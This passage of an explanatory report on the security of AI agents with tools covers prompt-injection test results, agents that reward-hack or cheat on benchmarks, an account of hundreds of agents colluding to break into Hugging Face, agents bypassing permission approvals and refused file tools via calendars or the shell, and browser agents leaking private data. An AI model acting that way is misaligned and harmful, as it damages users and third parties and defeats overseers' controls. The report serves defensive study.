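Even with exact figures, the two need not agree, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose that on 7% of tasks one attempt in 70 succeeds, and on the rest none do. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of a success within 100 attempts, averaged over all tasks, is only about 5.3%, because 93% of tasks stay safe however often the attacker tries. For the same average rate, differences between tasks always lower this chance. Learning has the opposite effect, because each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

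Even for one model, an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the older Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen, without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, 25 of them would almost certainly include a success, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was only 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

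The models of late 2026 do better on fixed sets of known attacks. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios, and tested recent models on them. The system card from Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. The strongest model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give false confidence, since a model may resist known attacks and fail against new ones. Its other tests of Fable 5.1 gave very different results:

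| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a computer through its screen, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a browser, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The safeguards include probes that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a classifier also blocked dangerous actions.

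Gray Swan built the stronger coding attacker by training it longer and on more varied attacks. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it succeeded at least once in 38 of them without the probes and in 36 with them. Switching to this attacker raised the attack success rate even more for another model, Claude Opus 5, from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios. A low rate may therefore mean only that nobody has trained a good enough attacker yet.

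Much of Fable 5.1's weakness came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's system uses to answer requests that a classifier flags as possible hacking. Opus 4.8 was answering in every case where the stronger attacker succeeded. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier did not choose requests at random, and the ones it passed on may have been harder to resist. The attack success rate for the whole system matters more to users, because they cannot choose which model answers.

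Anthropic considers these coding tests harsher than real conditions, because attackers rarely know the exact task or get to make 200 attempts unnoticed. That is reasonable for a company's private systems, but less so for public repositories, because anyone can buy access to a popular coding agent and practise on a copy of the repository before planting text in the real one.

Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures already describe the previous version. OpenAI's models have improved too. The company trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as its most robust model up to then. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content still succeeded more often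 than direct ones in that model's tests. OpenAI calls that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly more robust".

An average over many attacks can also understate the danger from one effective attack. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise one agent on average. But an attacker can test many emails in private and send only the best. If that email worked as reliably as the prompt in Anthropic's exercise, and the thousand agents used the same model with similar settings, it would compromise nearly all of them.

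## What goes wrong when nobody attacks the agent?

An agent can do harm even if nobody has planted anything in its context. In its comments to NIST, Anthropic describes a working, uncompromised agent that pursues its user's request and stays within its permissions, but still causes damage in a way the user never meant to allow. It argues that NIST's guidance on securing AI systems covers outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it, but not this case.

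### Three harmful routes

In Anthropic's simplest example, a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all those from a particular person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Suppose the mailbox holds 900 emails from the last month and 400 from that person, with 30 in both groups. The user expects the agent to delete 30 emails, but it deletes 900 + 400 − 30 = 1,270. The agent's reading is arguably the more natural one, so a human assistant could have made the same mistake. Many would have asked before deleting so much, though.

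In another example, an agent without email access finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation. Whoever set its permissions thought of the calendar as a way to arrange meetings, but an invitation also carries text to another person. The workaround is helpful if the agent lacks email only because nobody has connected it yet, but if the company wants a person to approve every outgoing message, it bypasses that approval. The permissions look the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell from them which one applies.

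Anthropic also imagines an agent that has no access to the personnel system but deduces employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. For example, if a budget allows $410,000 for a team of four and three offer letters add up to $305,000, the fourth person earns $105,000. The agent had permission to read all of those documents. The company wanted to keep salaries private, but its file permissions didn't stop anyone from working them out by combining files they were allowed to read. An employee could do the same sum, but few employees read everything in shared storage, and an agent may do so routinely.

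### Is it a security incident?

Organisations use the definition of an incident to decide what to log, report and investigate. The US federal definition, published on govinfo, covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority". It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

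Anthropic objects that the agent arguably passes the test of lawful authority, because the user had granted it the calendar access it used. Anthropic adds that the harm in such cases often comes from what the agent does in the world, while confidentiality, integrity and availability describe the state of data.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability fit the examples better than this suggests. Govinfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* defines integrity to include guarding against improper destruction of information, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. Deleting 1,240 emails that the user wanted to keep damages both. Confidentiality means preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including those that protect personal privacy. Anthropic sees no technical breach in the salary example, but the agent did get around a restriction that was probably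 meant to keep salaries private. The main difficulty is deciding whether the agent had authority, since the user did tell it to delete emails.

The part of the definition about policies would narrow the gap, but Anthropic's comments don't discuss it. If a company's policy forbids agents to contact people or work out anyone's pay, the calendar message and the salary calculation are incidents even if the agent's permissions allow them. But the company has to write that policy before the agent finds a way to do these things, and no ordinary policy would cover the email deletion.

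NIST's advice on handling incidents has a similar gap. Anthropic points out that all seven of NIST's sample incidents begin with "an attacker", and that the advice on detection focuses on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent using valid credentials for permitted actions would show none of these signs. A draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version did not.

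NIST had recognised the problem by 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that CAISI's request for comments asked about uncompromised models that do harm through misaligned objectives or specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal but not its purpose. They also report that Microsoft, like Anthropic, told NIST that the current definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, and asked for new ones. Most responding organisations wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one. Anthropic asked for a shared vocabulary rather than a strict test, because whether an action counts as a failure often depends on what the user intended.

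### What a goal adds to a bug

Ordinary software also does damage that its permissions allow. If a clean-up script takes a folder's name from a setting and the setting is blank, the script may delete everything its account can delete. Engineers call this a bug and handle it with tests, backups and a fix to the script. On this view, Anthropic has described bugs in a new kind of program, and they call for better testing rather than a new category of harm.

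The comparison works well for the email deletion, since a badly written search filter would have the same effect, but less well for the calendar message. The clean-up script has a fault in one place, which a developer can find and correct, and it stops with an error if an administrator withdraws its permission to delete files. An agent that lacks a permission may look for another way to get the same result, so withdrawing the permission may not prevent that result.

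As before, G is everything the account and the harness permit. Let S be all the ways to satisfy the request as the user worded it, and let I be all the ways the user would accept. The harmful routes are in both G and S but outside I. A developer can check a fixed program's routes against I before release, but an agent searches G for something in S while it works. A more capable agent finds more routes, including some that nobody considered when setting the permissions. Anthropic acknowledges that this ability is also why people use agents. An administrator can make G smaller, but has to close every harmful route, not just the obvious one. The damage from an overlooked route depends on what G contains, and losing a production database or a cloud account is much worse than losing a month of email.

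### How often do agents take such routes?

Researchers have mostly measured reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent passes a task's checks or reaches its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using,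 and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, because Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a particular model.

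These percentages apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and not to agents' work in general, because a test for cheating needs tasks in which cheating is possible, and many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut. The average also gives every scenario equal weight, however common it is in practice, and counts fooling a scorer the same as deleting another team's file. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the low scores more credible. It funds the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

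Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, though four models cheated more when instructed not to. The models that still cheated shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, much as the agent without email turned to the calendar.

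Cases of cheating are difficult to count. Researchers usually rely on human inspection or another model's judgement, and both can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead builds known shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect their use. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss cases. Asking the models was not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

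Evidence from outside tests is mostly anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them, often under more than one label, and put 43.4% under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions and 6.0% under reward hacking. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and without a count of the runs that went well, they can't show how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that users complain more often about agents doing too much than about reward hacking. Some products now try to catch agents doing too much automatically.

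### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

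OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some were accidentally given tasks that were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. These agents began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents ended up exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They split the work of fooling the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

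According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found a different main motive. The agents could already produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs there would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not actually check how the flags were obtained.

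The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Imitation may explain some of this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. However, Vaid studied cheating on tests, which is a much smaller step than a break-in.

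OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Californian broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

Unlike the agents in Anthropic's examples, these agents had no authority over the systems they entered, so the federal definition of an incident clearly covers the break-in. The cause was similar, though, because no outsider had manipulated the agents and they were pursuing the passing score their task called for. The circumstances were unusual, since the benchmark told the agents to hack and some of them could not succeed honestly. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. METR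 could not query that model, worked within a scope OpenAI had set, and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the records.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

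OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help Bonta's case, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee, and AISI notes that reports of cheating by leading models go back more than a year. But a developer that expects its agents to cheat on a test might not expect them to break into another company.

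## What do a shell and a code interpreter let an agent reach?

How much harm an agent can do, with or without an attacker, depends on what its tools can reach. The shell alone can reach almost everything on a computer.

### One tool for every program

A shell takes a line of text, works out which programs it names and asks the operating system to start them. It can also connect programs, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent needs to know how many invoices contain the word "overdue". With Bash, the most common shell on Linux, it could run:

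```
grep -l "overdue" invoices/*.txt | wc -l
```

The shell replaces `invoices/*.txt` with the names of the text files in the folder. It then starts grep, which lists the files containing the word, and wc, which counts the lines in that list. Nobody had to write an invoice-counting tool, because both programs were already on the computer.

Coding agents need a shell to build programs and run tests. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) adds that shells are increasingly useful for office work too, since an agent can use installed programs to search files or extract the text of a PDF. In *Claude Agent SDK* (2025), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar gives the example of adding up someone's spending on taxi apps. An email search alone might return many messages for the model to read. An agent with Bash can save the messages to a file, search it for prices, add them up and keep the line numbers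 so that it can check each charge. A long list of specialised tools also takes up context, because the model has to read every tool's description.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested how much a computer helps models with tasks other than programming. They gave seven models a virtual computer with Bash and a file editor, and compared their results with their direct answers. In one chemistry task, a model had only the names of some compounds, so it installed a program that converts names into molecular structures. The largest gain was in mathematics, where Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 26.0% to 41.5%. But the smaller Qwen3-4B's score fell from 46.0% to 32.5% on the same problems, and GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine.

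### Code interpreters, on a laptop and on a server

An interpreter runs a program directly from its source text. The model writes a script in a language such as Python or JavaScript, and the harness passes it to the interpreter. Scripts suit calculations and loops that would be awkward to write as shell commands.

A code interpreter usually lets an agent reach as much as a shell does, though it may seem safer. Python's standard library has functions that open files, connect to the network and start other programs, so a two-line script can run any command that a shell could. What a script can reach depends on which functions it can call. JavaScript in a web page can't freely open files on the user's disk, because the browser gives it no function for that. The same language can do so under Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Some harnesses deliberately limit which functions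 a script can call. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script with loops and conditions, but the script can act only through tools that the developer approved.

An interpreter on a user's laptop normally runs with that user's authority, and the user usually sets the task. An interpreter on a company's server may run under a service account with access to every customer's records while handling requests from thousands of strangers. If it runs in the same process as the application, a script may also be able to read passwords that the application holds in memory. Goel describes an agent that helps developers across a company and has access to all of the company's source code. An employee who can't open a certain project could ask the agent for its contents, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

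A server can also be the safer place, because a company can run each script in a fresh container that holds only the files for one request, while a laptop often holds years of private files and passwords. But the company has to know that it is running an interpreter. Microsoft (2026) found a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, that let a single prompt open the calculator on the machine running the agent. Security researchers often use the calculator as harmless proof that they could have started any program. The model had only chosen a tool and filled in its parameters, but the framework passed those parameters into code.

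### What a command can use without asking

A command that an agent runs on a developer's laptop normally has the developer's ambient authority. That typically includes:

| On the laptop | Example | What a command could do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code, contracts, family photographs | Read, change or delete them, whatever the task |
| Saved credentials | Keys for servers and cloud accounts | Log in elsewhere as the developer |
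| Environment variables | A password that a program receives when it starts | Use it, print it or send it on |
| Network | The internet and the company's internal servers | Download code, send out data, query internal systems |
| Local services | A test database that accepts connections only from the laptop | Read or change its records |
| Start-up files | Commands that run whenever a terminal opens | Add a command that runs later, after the agent has finished |

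*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) contrasts agents such as OpenClaw with the libraries that programmers build into their own applications. A programmer who uses a library decides what privileges the finished application gets, whereas a local agent arrives as a complete program and runs with all the privileges of whoever starts it. The agent has this access even when it is working correctly, and its add-ons can inherit it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that scripts in an installed skill can often use every credential available to the agent, without separate authorisation for each one.

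Environment variables are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any folder. They are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts, and developers often use them to keep passwords out of source code. A shell started by the agent usually receives all of the agent's environment variables. In *Ring-0 by Default*, a comparison of coding agents with operating systems, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes.

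Local services are another weak point, because some trust any program on the same computer. Microsoft (2026) warns that if an agent can browse untrusted pages and connect to such services, a page may be able to attack them through the agent. It recommends that local services check who is connecting, even when the connection comes from the same computer.

By contrast, a narrow tool called `read_sales_note` takes no arguments and returns the text of one file. The harness may still have all the authority in the table, but the model can use it only through the tool, and the tool opens only that file. A reviewer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code. The note could still contain planted instructions, but an agent with no other tool could do little in response except give a misleading answer.

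An agent with only narrow tools can do only what those tools allow. Microsoft (2026) compares calling them to running commands in a sandbox made up of everything the agent can do. An attacker who influences the agent's plan can still misuse the tools but can't add new ones.

### Why checks on single tools weaken

Many coding agents have a shell as well as separate tools for reading and writing files. The file-writing tool can check each path and refuse to write outside the project folder. But a shell command can write outside that folder without calling the file-writing tool, so the check never runs.

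*Ring-0 by Default* reports that three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, checked access in individual tools rather than across the whole process, so the shell could complete a write that a file tool had refused. Some of their settings run the shell in a sandbox or ask the user for approval, which helps unless the user turns these protections off. The gap matters even without an attacker, because Gemini CLI's agent repeatedly switched to the shell after its file tool had refused.

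Removing the shell can sharply reduce what an agent can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 security-relevant outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a password file, and identifies which of them several agents could bring about. The planning mode of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, restricts ordinary file editing but keeps the shell, and it can reach the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the shell, which cuts the number from 552 to 76. A mode's name is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can do in it. The counts cover what is possible, not what is likely, and they weight every outcome equally.

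A harness could instead check the shell commands, but the text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. The command `make test` looks the same in every project but runs whatever commands each project's developers listed under "test". The effect of `rm -r "$FOLDER"/*` depends on the value of FOLDER, and a blank value is as dangerous as the blank setting in the clean-up script described earlier. Kim and colleagues mention commands that download a script and run it at once. A checker that reads only the command can't inspect that script, because the script hasn't been downloaded yet.

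A command can also start a program that starts others, and each normally inherits the same account and environment variables. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but cannot monitor what happens once another process takes over. Attackers use this to run a forbidden program through a permitted one.

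More careful analysis can't remove the problem entirely. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, implies that no program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will ever take a given action, such as deleting a file. A checker could refuse every command it can't fully analyse, but then it would refuse the commands that run most projects' tests.

Lists of approved commands also have to cover the many ways to do a task. *TerminalWorld* (2026) took tasks from recordings of people working at a terminal and gave them to agents. The median overlap between the agents' commands and the people's was 21.4%. An administrator who approved only the commands that people had used would block much of the agents' legitimate work. A longer list would allow more of that work, but would also be more likely to include a program that can start other programs.

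Checking a command's text can still stop obvious mistakes. *CARE* (2026) presents a checker that examines each command before it runs, along with details such as the location of the project folder. The checker doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular file deleted. The paper describes it as an addition to sandboxing, not a replacement. *AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check closer to the effects by examining system calls, the requests a process makes to the operating system to open a file or start a program. For `make test`, such a checker would detect the files the tests try to open. A language model then judges whether the task needs each access, and it can be wrong.

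### Naming the risks

Goel's paper, published in May 2026, sorts the risks of agents with tools into six overlapping categories. Two of them concern excess authority. In a capability–intent mismatch, the agent has more powerful tools than its job requires, such as a shell when it only has to read and write text files. In ambient authority leakage, the tools may suit the job, but the environment adds authority that the job doesn't need. For example, a coding agent that needs a shell to run tests might also find cloud keys in its container. The distinction helps the developer choose the right remedy, which is to remove the shell in the first case and the keys in the second.

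The third category, indirect secret exposure, covers secrets that leak through something other than the agent's answer, such as when a failed build prints a password to a log. The fourth, state persistence and propagation, covers changes that affect later work, such as an edit to a settings file that a live system loads the next day. The fifth is prompt injection.

The last category is composition and chaining, in which tools that are safe separately become dangerous together. For example, an agent might have no shell, but have one tool to edit files and another to run a project's tests. Tests are programs, so if the agent is allowed to edit them, it can write almost any code into a test and run it. A reviewer who approved the two tools separately could easily miss this.

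Goel also tested simple defences on the GPT-5.1 agent described earlier, with ten runs before and ten after each change. On a task that needed only file access, the agent used its shell in four of ten runs, and in none after Goel removed the shell. It exposed secrets from environment variables in all ten runs, and in none after Goel removed the secrets. Filtering planted instructions worked less well, reducing failures from nine runs to five. The first two results are almost true by definition, since an agent can't use a shell or reveal a secret that isn't there. They are useful mainly because they show that these defences hardly affected the agent's work. It completed its task in six runs instead of seven without the shell, a difference that chance could easily explain, and in all ten without the secrets.

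OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, includes unexpected code execution as the fifth entry, ASI05, in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. Microsoft describes this as turning code that an agent writes or starts into "unintended execution, compromise, or escape". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents producing or running unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. Misused tools and inherited credentials have separate entries, ASI02 and ASI03, so a single bad shell command can fall under all three.

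The word "unexpected" fits the Semantic Kernel flaw because a tool parameter should not have been able to start a program. It is harder to apply to a coding agent, whose users expect it to run new code all day. There the question is whether a particular script does something the user or the company would not accept. A person could read each script before it runs, but that would make the agent much slower and less useful, so in practice isolation has to provide much of the protection.

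### Is a shell worth the risk?

Replacing the shell with narrow tools has a measurable cost. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared several ways of connecting the same models to their work. They used two benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, with 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents, with 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. The average scores were:

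| What the model could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Scripts limited to approved tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and approved tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

Bash alone also needed 19% to 72% fewer tokens than the approved tools, so it was cheaper. Adding the approved tools to Bash did not detectably change the overall score. It would not have made the agent safer either, because the agent could still have used the shell.

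Bash's advantage on TheAgentCompany may partly reflect the quality of the other tools. The benchmark has no tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 themselves, and agents might have scored higher with a better set. Developers also train leading models to use Bash, so training them on other tools could narrow the gap. On APEX-Agents, which comes with its own tools, Bash added only 4.8 to 7.4 points. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell helps more with programming and moving between applications than with professional judgement. If so, banks and law firms, which hold much confidential material, might lose relatively little performance by using narrow tools.

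Mak and colleagues recommend Bash where a company can isolate the code the agent runs. Where security or legal rules require a fixed list of tools, they recommend scripts limited to approved tools. Shihipar recommends structured tools for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, and Bash for work that combines files and programs.

A company can give one agent both a shell and fixed tools. The wholesaler's sales agent needs some freedom, because a fixed tool for adding up orders would have left out the returned goods unless a developer had thought of them. The company could give the agent a shell in a container that holds only copies of the orders, the returns and the note. A separate tool could email the report, always to the sales director's address. The shell must then have no network connection, or the agent could send the figures to someone else without using the email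 tool.

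## What changes when the agent works in a browser, a database or a cloud account?

A container limits what an agent can do to the computer it runs on. It protects a bank account, a customer database or a company's servers much less, because these are on other computers and the agent acts on them by sending requests with a valid credential. The harm a request can do depends on what the credential allows, who can put text in front of the agent, what the request can change, and whether anyone can undo the change.

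### A browser that is already logged in

When someone logs in to a website, the site sends her browser a session cookie, a long random string. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the site treats those requests as hers. A browser in daily use may hold live sessions for her email, bank, several shops and her employer's personnel system.

An agentic browser, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, lets a model read pages, click and type in the user's own browser. The agent needs no passwords for sites where the user is already logged in, because the browser sends the user's cookies with the agent's requests. The agent can therefore do anything those sites let the user do, and the sites usually can't tell which of them clicked.

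Nearly every web page contains text that someone else wrote, such as reviews, comments, adverts or incoming email. In response to that text, an agent could send a message, place an order, publish a post or change a password. Browsers have no general undo for these actions, so whether they can be reversed depends on the site. A shop may cancel an order if the user notices within the hour, and a mail service may keep deleted messages for some weeks. A bank transfer may be irreversible, and somebody may read a public post before the user removes it.

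### What the same-origin policy leaves to people

The same-origin policy keeps websites apart inside one browser. A page's origin has three parts: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name and the port number. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as:

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

A browser lets a script on one page read another page's data only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme, host and port. The http and https versions of a page therefore have different origins. The rule also stops a script on a shoe shop's page from reading a bank statement open in another tab.

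The policy does not restrict people. If the user copies her account number from the bank's page and pastes it into the shop's form, the browser does not stop her. Li and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that people carry out most interactions between sites and can judge the risks.

That assumption fails when an agent works across several sites where the user is logged in. Suppose the user asks it to check a payment on the bank's page and then answer a question in a public forum. The bank's figures are still in the agent's context when it opens the forum. If someone has posted a comment there asking agents to mention their user's last payment in any reply, the agent may do so. The browser allows this because the agent reads one page and later writes on another, without any script reading data across origins.

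Wang and colleagues tested whether planted instructions could make five agentic browsers leak private data. They imitated ten kinds of private page, including a bank, an inbox and a pharmacy, and five sites where people post or submit text. The agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on a public page that contained a planted instruction. They counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the attacker wanted. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, did so in 99 of 150 runs. It leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs on the imitation of Google Forms, where the attacker owns the form, and in 12 of 30 on the imitation of GitHub, where the attacker can only post.

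Those samples are small because someone had to run Atlas by hand. The open-source BrowserOS could be run 100 times for each pair of pages. With GPT-5.4 and the Reddit imitation, it leaked the data in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private page. The range rose to 31% to 73% when another model kept rewriting the planted text in response to failures.

BrowserOS also leaked data without any attack. Some web pages display a second site inside a frame. When the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on that page, it included private data from the frame every time, though this was arguably what the user had asked for. It never leaked data when it visited the two sites one after the other, with no planted text on either.

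Wang and colleagues also built a fix called SOPGuard, which labels whatever the agent reads with its origin. SOPGuard asks the user before the agent writes on a page with a different origin. It stopped every violation in the benchmark and made tasks 2% to 6% slower. However, the agent's model determines which earlier data went into new text, so an attack aimed at the labels might bypass SOPGuard.

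### How well do browser agents resist attacks?

Attackers, or at least people experimenting with attacks, already plant instructions for agents on live websites. Most of the examples in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) come from pages that a commercial browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at Perplexity and Purdue University, tested whether seven models would follow such instructions while doing a user's task.

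The test had 1,024 tasks, each with a web page, a user's request and a goal for the attacker. The agents worked in a sandbox with invented private data, and a fixed check determined whether the attack had met its goal. The first attempt used the planted text unchanged. If an attempt failed, one model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the text for the next attempt, up to a total of 64.

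| Model | Success with the original text | Success within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
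| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

For GPT-5.5, rewriting raised the number of successful attacks from 5 to 668. Most of the text now on the web is therefore fairly harmless to these models, but a patient attacker could do much better. The last column covers goals such as sending a message or changing a file. The two most resistant models failed far more often on the other goals, which only required a false or manipulated answer. A false answer can still do damage if the user acts on it.

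The attacker in this test had an unusual advantage, because the rewriting model was told how each attempt failed and could try again on the same task. The seven models also don't include the strongest ones of late 2026.

Recognising an attack did not reliably protect a model. In a separate test of 15 models, Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Blocking every flagged page would annoy users, since even GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at classifying pages, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven.

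Saban (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. Hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in none of 140 browser runs, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. An automated attacker that got five tries per case also failed. These results fit the low rates for unrevised text in the table, but they fit less well with the leaks that Wang and colleagues found using GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that the agents in that study were already writing a reply on the attacker's page, so the attack only had to add something to it.

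The same two models were much more vulnerable as coding agents. Instructions planted in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a type of task, succeeded on average 33% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 67% against GPT-5.4. Saban concludes that developers have trained these models mainly against attacks in the browser. A model's browser score is therefore not a reliable guide to its security when it has a shell.

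The user can also limit what a successful attacker gains. If the agent works in a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the forum, a comment there can't make the agent reveal her bank balance.

### When the agent writes its own SQL

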